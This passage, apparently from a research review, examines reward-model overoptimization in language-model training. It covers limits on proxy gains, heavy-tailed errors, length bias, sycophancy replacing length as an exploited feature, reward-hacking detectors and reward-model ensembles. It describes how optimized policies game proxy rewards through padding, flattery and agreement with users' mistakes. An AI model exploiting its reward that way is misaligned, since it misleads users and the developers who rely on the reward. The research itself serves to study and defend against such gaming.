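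The part with M comes from counting the relevant answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the best of the 2pM relevant answers, and the highest of N draws from a normal distribution averages at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

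Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this limit. A developer can rank about √(2M) answers completely by comparing every pair. The policy then favours the highest-ranked relevant answers as far as its KL budget allows. When both K and the number of useful comparisons are large, the gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit.

Suppose σ is 1, p is 0.01 and the developer has 300,000 comparisons. The data can then support a gain of at most 4.17, and reaching it takes at least 8.7 nats, or about 16,000 draws. Optimizing harder cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only 12%, to 4.69.

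The experiment updated Gao and colleagues' design. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy.

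For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √(log M) curve accounted for between 97.0% and 99.2% across all three proxy sizes, and still about 95% or 96% when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The evidence for the square root itself is weaker, because plain log M fitted the smallest proxy about as well, at 99.0%, and did clearly worse only for the two larger ones.

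These fits test the part of the law that concerns M, but Aouad and colleagues let K vary freely to find each peak, so they did not test how the gain depends on the smaller of the two quantities. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the law remains untested for reinforcement learning.

### Why the gold score falls

A limit on the gain explains why the gold score stops rising, but not why it falls. Aouad and colleagues' proof uses an ideal proxy, which is the average gold score for each answer given the data, and optimizing harder against it never lowers the expected gold score. The expected gold score can fall only when a proxy's errors are more harmful than those of this ideal proxy.

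One candidate is an error with a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal between 0 and 1 and a measure equal to the goal plus an independent error. They select only the cases whose measure is above a cut-off and keep raising the cut-off. If the error is exponential, the average goal rises and then levels off. If the error follows a power law, the average goal rises, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been without selection.

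This happens because power-law errors exceed the cut-off by an amount proportional to it. If the density falls as x^(−3.5), errors above x exceed it by x/1.5 on average. With a cut-off of 10, a worthless case needs an error above 10 to pass, and those that pass score 16.7 on average. A perfect case needs an error above only 9, and those that pass score 16.0 on average. Because the worthless cases that pass score higher on average, raising the cut-off further removes a larger share of the perfect cases than of the worthless ones.

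El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how selective one can be under these assumptions. If the measure and the goal correlate at 0.9, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) prove that a KL budget does not protect against such errors. Suppose the probability of an error above x is x^(−3). A policy that raises the probability of errors above 1,000 to 1% increases the average proxy score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same increase with only 0.0003 nats. In both cases the true objective hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. If the error were normal with the same standard deviation, the same increase would require 150 nats.

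Such policies exist whenever the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, though training may not find them. Developers can rule them out by capping the reward, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap also distorts the reward if the true objective is heavy-tailed. For example, a capped reward for a trading system would penalize all losses beyond the cap equally.

If the proxy's errors are independent of the goal, selection can at worst bring the goal back to its starting average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors depend on the goal, with a thicker tail where the goal is worse. Strict selection then lowers the goal without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

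Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine two cases in which the error can depend on the goal. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selection always raises the goal, whatever their correlation. In the other case, the error follows a power law, and large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. Selection lowers the goal to its minimum in this case, and does so faster if the error's tail is lighter, because an error of a given size then requires a lower goal. With independent errors, a lighter tail makes the problem milder instead.

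| Error | Relation to the goal | Average goal under ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Independent, or jointly normal with a more variable goal | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Independent of a bounded goal | Rises, then levels off |
| Power law | Independent of a bounded goal | Rises, then returns to its starting average |
| Power law | Large errors mostly where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum |
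| Power law | Thicker tail where the goal is worse | Can fall without limit |

Kwa and colleagues also checked which kind of error real reward models have. They scored 16,000 answers from a chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were close to normal. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might turn up worse cases, but these reward models do not look heavy-tailed.

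With light tails and independent errors, the gold score should have kept rising in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors were probably not independent, and that answers the proxy overrated tended to be bad in other ways, as overlong answers were in the two-feature model. Heavy tails are enough to cause a decline, but they probably do not explain the one Gao and colleagues measured.

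### When the path meets a limit

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turn without assuming random error. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. The frequencies have to satisfy constraints, so the possible policies form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners.

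An optimizer that always moves in the steepest direction starts by moving straight toward higher proxy reward. True reward also rises if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of true reward. Eventually the optimizer reaches a face of the solid and can only slide along it. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from that of true reward, true reward falls. Each further face changes the direction again, and the proxy rises less steeply on each stretch of the path than on the one before.

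In a small example, the true value first rises with the proxy score and then falls. Suppose an answer has room for six units of text. A point of explanation takes up two units and a line of padding takes up one, and each adds 1 to the proxy score. The reader gains 3 in true value from each point of explanation and loses 1 from each line of padding. Starting from an empty answer, the steepest path adds the two in equal numbers until the answer is full, with two of each. The proxy score and the true value are then both 4. From there, the only way to raise the proxy score is to replace each point of explanation with two lines of padding. Every replacement adds 1 to the proxy score and takes 5 from the true value. The answer ends up with six lines of padding, a proxy score of 6 and a true value of −6.

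The proxy in this example gives two features equal weight, and optimization pushes on both equally until it reaches the limit. After that, it pushes only on the feature that is easier to increase. The constraint causes this concentration, much as the loan applicants in Ahmadi et al. change only the feature with the best return. The concentration begins at the point where the true value starts to fall.

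Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with proxies that blended the true reward with a random one in varying proportions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the tests. This figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often deliberately designed rewards fail this way.

They also derive a stopping rule, which requires an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below the sine of that bound times the proxy's steepest possible gain. In the example, the gain after the limit is 32% of the steepest, so any bound between about 18 and 90 degrees would stop training at the bend. The rule prevented every decline in true reward in their tests, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending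 on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops training when any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even though most of them would have kept rising.

### One large error among many

Optimization can concentrate on a single feature even without a constraint. Suppose a broad proxy's total error is the sum of separate errors on many features. A very large total can come from many moderate errors or from one enormous error, and which is more likely depends on the tails of the error distributions.

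Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, works out how a large total splits between two independent errors with the same distribution. If the density falls as e^(−x²), like a bell curve, the split is almost always even. If it falls as e^(−√x) or follows a power law, one error makes up nearly the whole total. With a simple exponential, which is the boundary between these cases, every split is equally likely.

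If two errors add up to 100 and each has a density proportional to x^(−4) above 1, a split of 99 and 1 is about 400,000 times as likely as an even split. If the densities are instead proportional to e^(−x²) and the errors add up to 10, an even split is e^50 times as likely as a split of 10 and 0.

*The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) states the same result for any number of independent terms with a common, suitably heavy-tailed distribution. The chance that the sum exceeds a very high level is the same as the chance that its largest term does. Physicists call this the single big jump. When terms depend on one another, a large term can make others large too. In the model of *Big jump principle for heavy-tailed random walks with correlated increments* (2021), the steps that follow the jump also contribute to the total.

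Strong optimization can therefore concentrate by itself, even against a proxy that counts many features. The sixteen small habits in the two-feature model each moved by half a standard deviation because their distributions were normal. If the distributions had heavy tails, an extreme score would probably come from one habit taken to an absurd degree, such as an answer consisting almost entirely of compliments. That habit could be different for each prompt. A developer who looked only at averages over thousands of answers would then see sixteen modest shifts and might conclude that the pressure was well spread.

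This effect is strongest at extreme scores. At moderate scores, a broad proxy's total can still come from many ordinary errors. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured also had light tails, which favour an even spread among similar features.

### The same KL on one feature or sixteen

Neither scaling law contains the number of features. If the features are normally distributed, a budget of 2.5 nats can move one feature by 2.24 standard deviations or sixteen features by 0.56 each. In both cases d is 1.58, so each formula, with the same coefficients, gives the same gold score for both, even where the harm would be very different.

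Any effect of concentration would have to come through the coefficients, and no experiment has isolated it. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model, the data, the policy and the penalty. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, the proxy's size, the noise in the labels and the method of selection. Some of these changes may also have altered how many features the proxy overrated, but neither team measured that. Larger reward models have a smaller β, possibly because they overrate fewer features, overrate the same ones by less, or have errors spread over more features. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could train proxies with known errors planted in one, four or sixteen features, keep the total variance of the errors equal, and compare their β values.

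## Answer length as a single easy feature

Researchers have not planted known errors in this way, but they have studied the preference for long answers, an error that many reward models learn on their own. Length is easy to count, so researchers can measure how much of an optimizer's gain comes from it.

### How much of the gain is length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three kinds of data: human comparisons of answers to open questions (WebGPT), Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). They then used PPO to optimize 7-billion-parameter language models against each reward model.

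To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Answers in the same bin are nearly the same length, so length explains very little of any gain within a bin. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so length accounted for 98% of the gain.

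| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell in the same bin. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, length's share was 85%. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from adding words.

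The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. The resulting models did about as well as those trained on the learned reward. The judges were OpenAI models simulating human preferences, and they may favour long answers. But extra length can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the length-only reward produced answers of 118 tokens that won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add more description to reach the target length.

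In the two-feature model, length's share of the reward gain equals its share of the variance in the score, which is the square of its correlation with the score. The correlations in the table therefore predict shares of 52%, 30% and 45%, and the measured shares are well above all three. The comparison is rough, since the correlations are for answers to the same prompt and the bins mix prompts, but it suggests that PPO relied on length even more than the reward model did. A policy can perhaps lengthen all its answers with one general change, but it has to improve their content question by question.

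The preference data alone do not explain such high correlations, because the preferred answer was the longer one in only 56% to 63% of pairs. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. Wang and colleagues argue that length gets disproportionate weight because a single score can represent it more easily than a subtle quality such as conciseness.

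When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the results varied by dataset. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward disappeared, and the new policy wrote shorter answers that beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 53%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

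Newer reward models do not all share this bias. In a test of only three pairs of answers in *reward-lens* (2026), one model penalized length and another was neutral.

### Training without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. Rearranging the two-feature model's formula for the ideal policy gives an implied score for each answer under any policy. This score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. Training adjusts the policy until the differences between implied scores predict people's choices.

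In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three direct alignment algorithms on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The gold score was the win rate as judged by GPT-4. It rose and then fell as the KL budget grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. With loose budgets, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

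Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the implied score could be explained by answer length. This share is close to a direct measure of concentration, because in the two-feature model it would be 80%, the same as length's share of the KL budget. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models, and at every model size it explained more when the KL budget was tight. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features.

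Smaller models relied more on length and declined sooner, with the smallest showing signs of overoptimization almost at once. This suggests that concentrating optimization on one feature speeds up exploitation, but smaller models are also worse in other ways, so their early decline may have little to do with length. At a given model size, length mattered most at small budgets, where the win rate was still rising, and less at the large budgets where it fell, which suggests the opposite.

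Singhal and colleagues found mixed effects of the budget with PPO. A stronger KL penalty raised length's share of the gain on RLCD, from 73% to 81%, but lowered it slightly on Stack and more clearly on WebGPT.

### Blocking the favoured feature

Rafailov and colleagues then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction. This changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell, and they note that the correction "might even exacerbate" the problem. When KL was tightly limited, the corrected model won less often than the standard one, although it did better once they adjusted the win rates for length.

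Blocking a feature could make the true objective start to decline sooner. Suppose a proxy counts substance, length and flattery, which contribute 1, 4 and 1 to the variance of the score. At pressure λ, substance adds λ to the true objective, flattery subtracts 0.4λ², and length has no effect. The true objective therefore peaks at λ = 1.25 whether or not the proxy counts length. Reaching that pressure takes 4.7 nats with length in the proxy and 1.6 nats without it.

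| KL budget | True gain, length counted | True gain, length removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 nats | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 6.25 nats | 0.61 | 0 |

Removing length speeds up both the improvement and the decline. A harmless feature that absorbs most of the optimization pressure wastes effort, but it also delays the exploitation of harmful features. If long answers were harmful, there would be more reason to remove length.

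The effect also depends on how the developer controls training. With a fixed KL budget, the optimization pressure that went into length moves to the other features. With a fixed penalty per nat, λ stays the same, so substance and flattery move exactly as far as before and the policy uses less KL. GRPO increases the pressure on the other features even with a fixed penalty, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Without length, that deviation falls from √6 to √2, so every remaining feature counts 1.7 times as much.

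*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this kind of redirection in real reward models. The redirection requires a model that relies on several correlated features, each carrying some information about quality. When developers suppress length, sycophancy and expressed confidence are the features most likely to take its place.

*ODIN* (2024) tries to remove the effect of length on reward by giving the reward model two outputs, or heads, whose sum has to predict people's choices. Training pushes one head to correlate with length and the other not to. The developer then discards the length head and optimizes against the other. The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out comparisons dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

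The new reward was less fully separated from length than the correlation suggests. Where people had preferred the shorter answer, its accuracy was 45%, up from 39% for the ordinary reward but still below chance. Where they had preferred the longer one, accuracy fell from 87% to 82%. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that the new reward chose the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary one. The training procedure calculated the correlation over batches of different prompts, which may have left a preference for length among answers to the same prompt.

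GPT-4 nevertheless rated policies trained on the remaining head above the ordinary ones at almost every answer length, even when the ordinary policies also had a length penalty. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred them, and more strongly when the answers were longer. These tests measured overall quality, so they do not show whether sycophancy or confident wording increased.

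### When optimization increases agreement

If sycophancy is a likely substitute for length, it is important to know when optimization will increase it. Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. They compare the average of e^(λ × score) under the starting policy for answers with the feature and answers without it. If the average is higher for answers with the feature, the ideal policy at pressure λ shows the feature more often than the starting policy does, and if it is lower, the ideal policy shows the feature less often.

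This amounts to comparing the two groups' average scores when pressure is weak. Under strong pressure, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few unusually high-scoring answers can decide the outcome.

Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which strong optimization reduces agreement with the user's mistake instead of increasing it. Every answer that agrees scores 1, while answers that correct the mistake usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose one correction in ten scores 5 and half of all starting answers agree. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 against 0.5, so weak pressure increases it slightly, to about 51%. As the pressure grows, agreement returns to 50% at λ = 0.3 and falls to 15% at λ = 1, where the high-scoring corrections make up most of the answers.

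If the rare high scores instead belong to answers that agree with the user, weak optimization reduces sycophancy slightly, but strong optimization raises it to 85%. A developer who tested only a lightly optimized model would conclude that training had reduced sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as predicted. The same reward model can therefore encourage a feature on one prompt and discourage it on another, so an average over all prompts could hide both changes.

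They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps agreement from increasing. The penalty moves probability from agreeing answers to correcting ones but leaves the proportions within each group unchanged. For example, if training favoured long corrections over short ones, it would still do so with the penalty.

### Adding features by hand

A designer can also add features instead of removing one. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) built rewards from features that anyone can inspect. They started with length (the number of words divided by 100), then multiplied it by the share of three-word sequences that were not repeats, and then by a measure of relevance to the question.

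The final version dropped the length reward for questions with a definite answer. It scored those answers on similarity to a reference answer and still penalized repetition. Open-ended questions kept the earlier three-part reward.

Kim and Seo trained models with 7 billion parameters on each reward for up to 5,000 PPO steps. Every 500 steps, they measured the gold score using a reward model with 34 billion parameters. The first two columns of figures below show rank correlations between proxy and gold scores across these checks, for two training datasets. A value of 1 means the gold score always rose when the proxy did.

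| Reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm | Score on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 | 7.4 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 | 13.1 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 | 22.6 |
| Separate rewards by question type | 0.99 | 0.97 | 34.9 |

When the reward was length alone, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. Singhal and colleagues trained for at most 400 steps, which may be why their length-only reward looked so good. Penalizing repetition made the fall much smaller, and adding relevance kept the gold score rising fairly reliably. Separating the question types gave the steadiest rise, although it started more slowly.

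This is the most direct evidence so far that a broader proxy can delay overoptimization, but Kim and Seo changed more than the number of features. Relevance alone failed in much the same way as length alone, so the benefit came from combining features that limit each other. They also chose each addition to fix a fault seen in the previous version, and the last addition used reference answers, which added information about what is correct. Sixteen features chosen without such knowledge might have helped much less.

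The way the features combine matters too. Kim and Seo found that multiplying them worked better than adding them. Suppose an answer has 200 words and a non-repetition score of 0.9, and padding it to 400 words halves that score to 0.45. With length counted in hundreds of words, the product stays at 1.8, but the sum rises from 2.9 to 4.45. Length dominates the sum because it has the widest range. Multiplying makes the reward for improving one feature depend on the answer's scores on the others.

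The last column of the table, which measures overlap with reference answers on a broad set of language tasks, gives reason to doubt the gold score. The starting model scored 34.9 on this measure, but a model trained directly on the gold reward model scored 17.3, so the gold score can rise while overlap falls sharply. The reward that separated question types was the only one of the four to avoid this drop. When Kim and Seo assigned the question types at random, the overlap score fell to 28.4, which suggests that part of the benefit came from applying the right features to the right questions.

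### Looking inside the reward

Designers can only block or balance features they know about. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for exploited features by reconstructing the reward from a model's behaviour. They train a network to distinguish the optimized model's answer from several answers by the starting model, so its score reflects whatever optimization changed. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, splits that score into contributions from many internal features, only a few of which are active for any one answer.

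They then flag features that contribute unusually heavily to the score on known examples of reward hacking. In a model with a length bias, they found 22 such features in four groups: eight for needless elaboration, six for restating points, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padding with lists. Pressure that looks concentrated on one feature when researchers count words can therefore be spread over many features inside the reward, so the number of features in a proxy depends on the level of description.

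The flagged internal features were also better than word count at detecting hacked answers. They ranked a hacked answer as more suspicious than an honest one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for length. When Beigi and colleagues retrained the model with a reward that penalized these features, the share of answers that were both longer and worse than alternatives fell from 42% to 16%. A simple length penalty reduced it only to 32%. In a separate experiment with an artificial gold reward, penalizing the flagged features cut the gap between proxy and gold scores from 1.86 to 0.41.

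The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is poorly suited to finding an unexpected substitute. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from ordinary scored answers instead. From 50 pairs, it produced six candidate ways to exploit a reward model, and retraining on data built around them made reward models more robust to several kinds of hacking. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) suppresses five known features at once by fixing typical values for the neurons that track them. That should limit substitution among those five, though optimization pressure could still move to a sixth.

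Exploitation of length may also be concentrated in some of a model's answers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) followed a policy through training and found that the share of answers exploiting length grew to 40%. Among the highest-scoring answers, 109 were exploitative and 10 were genuine. The scores of exploitative and genuine answers overlapped heavily, but the reward model's internal activity separated the two groups clearly. In the two-feature model, by contrast, the whole distribution shifts together. If harm grows more than proportionally with the size of the shift, a large change in 40% of answers does more damage than the same average change spread over all of them.

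## Several reward models that share their errors

A developer who doesn't know which features a reward model overrates can still train several reward models and combine their scores. This helps less the more the models' errors overlap, as the earlier example of four judges showed.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose each of k judges scores an answer at its true value plus an error. True values and errors are normally distributed with variance 1, the errors are independent of the true value, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The proxy is the average of the k scores. By a standard formula that Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply to reward models, the averaged error then has

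error variance = (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

Selecting for a high average raises the true value and the averaged error in proportion to their variances, so

real share of the gain = 1 / (1 + error variance)

With one judge, the error variance is 1 and half of the gain is real. Ten independent judges reduce the variance to 0.1, which makes 91% of the gain real. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the variance is 0.55 and the real share is only 65%. Adding more judges brings the error variance closer to the correlation but never below it, so the real share here can't exceed 67%.

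| Judges | Independent errors | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 74% | 63% |
| 10 | 91% | 78% | 65% |
| 100 | 99% | 83% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 83% | 67% |

Overlap in the judges' errors matters even more for the speed of exploitation. Afrin and Shihab prove that best-of-n overstates the quality of the answer it picks by at most √(2 × error variance × log n) on average, apart from any fixed offset in the judges' scores. With one judge and ten draws, this limit is 2.15 standard deviations of the judge's error. If the scores of ten judges are averaged, the limit reaches the same value after ten billion draws when their errors are independent, but after only 66 when their errors correlate at 0.5.

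Averaging the judges' scores also puts more optimization pressure on the errors they share. At a correlation of 0.5, half of each judge's error variance is shared and half is its own. The shared error takes up 25% of the KL budget with one judge and 32% with ten, so at 2.5 nats its shift increases from 1.12 to 1.27 standard deviations. The gain in true value increases by the same factor, from 1.58 to 1.80. As when length was removed from the proxy, the true objective can then peak after fewer nats, provided that the judges' own errors are harmless and the shared error does harm that accelerates as the error grows.

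Developers cannot find shared errors by looking for disagreement among judges. Afrin and Shihab point out that adding some quantity to each answer's true value and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores alone therefore cannot distinguish a good answer from one that every judge overrates. Developers need an outside measurement to tell them apart, and a single stronger judge is not enough, because its own random errors look the same as an error shared by all the others. Two outside measurements with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, would be enough.

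### Five reward models from one starting point

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports the first systematic test of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models. The team followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold scores. The five reward models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in random seed, which changed the order of the data and the initial values of the output layer. In some runs, the team reversed 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

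They combined the five scores in three ways. The first was the mean. The second, worst-case optimization, used the lowest score. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracted a multiple of the variance among the scores from their mean.

Suppose four members give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3, the worst case is 2, and the uncertainty-weighted score is 1 if the multiple is 0.5. An answer that all five members score at 3 gets 3 under every rule. The two answers therefore tie under the mean, while the other rules favour the one the members agree on.

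With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 draws, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single model's. With noisy labels, the improvement was about 75%. The gold score still peaked and then fell when the team averaged the reward models' scores with noisy labels, but it did not decline with either conservative rule.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced the decline in gold score but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the decline with almost no loss in performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop it, which eliminated much of the improvement.

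The members' disagreement during training helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% under uncertainty weighting. The policy trained on the mean was apparently finding answers that only some members overrated. Conservative rules discourage such answers, but they do not protect against answers that all five members overrate.

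### Reward models with different pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether more varied reward models would share fewer errors. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set their initial parameters and the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

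On Reddit post summarization, the largest reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But they often disagreed about which of 16 summaries was best. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 57% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 40% of the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues built some five-model ensembles from reward models that shared their pretraining and others from models that did not. With the largest reward models and best-of-64, summaries selected using a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. Averaging usually worked about as well as any other rule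 for combining scores. The conservative rules did slightly better only on summaries with the smaller reward models, which fits their success with Coste and colleagues' much smaller ones.

The reinforcement learning results show more directly whether an ensemble delays exploitation. The team trained a separate assistant for each weight of the KL penalty. A lower weight allows more optimization pressure. The table gives the larger reward model's scores for assistants trained against the smallest reward models. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

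| KL penalty weight | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The score was already falling at a weight of 0.05 with one reward model, but was still rising at that weight with an ensemble of five reward models that had different pretraining seeds. At 0.025, the ensemble's score fell much less than the single model's. Using a more varied set of reward models therefore delayed the decline and made it milder, at least in this setting. With larger reward models, the ensembles with different pretraining showed no decline in the range tested.

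These scores may be too favourable because the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model that was not trained on those data, showed more cases in which further optimization made the answers worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five changes in behaviour that the ensembles did not prevent. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of answers and were no more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers.

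The human comparisons gave little reason for the list habit. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy to answers unfamiliar to the reward models, which then all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Ensembles also helped least on the factual accuracy task. The team attributes this to every reward model there favouring the same simple strategy of writing very little. If so, an ensemble is least useful when one easy feature dominates the proxy.

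Coste and colleagues were more optimistic partly because their gold model also produced the training labels, so any bias toward lists in that model would have counted as true quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and examined the answers directly.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports the same limit for panels of language models that grade answers against checklists. It also warns against discarding the answers the judges disagree on most, because a single dissenting judge may have detected a safety problem that the others missed.

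### Guarding against every plausible reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) extend worst-case optimization from five scores to a much larger set of possible rewards. They assume only that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy under the starting policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward with that correlation. Even if five reward models all overrate lists, the set can include a reward under which lists are worthless.

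Let P be the rise in the average proxy score, in standard deviations under the starting policy. Let χ² be the variance, also under the starting policy, of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. In standard deviations of the true reward, the worst possible change is

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

The first term is the gain that the correlation guarantees, and the second is a penalty for changes in behaviour that the proxy score does not account for. If the probability ratio rises linearly with the proxy score, χ² equals P² and the penalty is zero. With r = 0.4 and P = 1, the true reward then rises by at least 0.4. If χ² is 1.5 instead, the true reward could fall by 0.25.

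Liu and colleagues compared this max-min method with an ensemble of five reward models, each with 70 million parameters. A reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the true scores. They also tested Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), an earlier method that penalizes the policy's distance from the starting policy, measured by the square root of χ².

| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
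|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −0.29 | 15.97 |
| Five-model ensemble | −0.17 | 16.12 |
| Max-min | −0.21 | 16.32 |
| ORPO | −0.23 | 16.51 |

The ensemble raised the proxy score the most and the true score the least. This is weak evidence against ensembles in general, because Liu and colleagues tested only the mean of models with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds. Coste and colleagues got better results with other ways of combining the models' scores, and Eisenstein and colleagues did so with more varied models. ORPO also beat max-min on the true score, although ORPO's usual tuning procedure relies on the true reward, which a developer would not have. Max-min did better under the worst-case reward, which it optimizes.

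Guarding against so many rewards also requires a good guess of r. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Only the policies trained with 0.3 and 0.4 did better on the true reward than the starting policy. When r is too low, the policy is trained to guard against implausible rewards, and when it is too high, the policy depends too much on the proxy.

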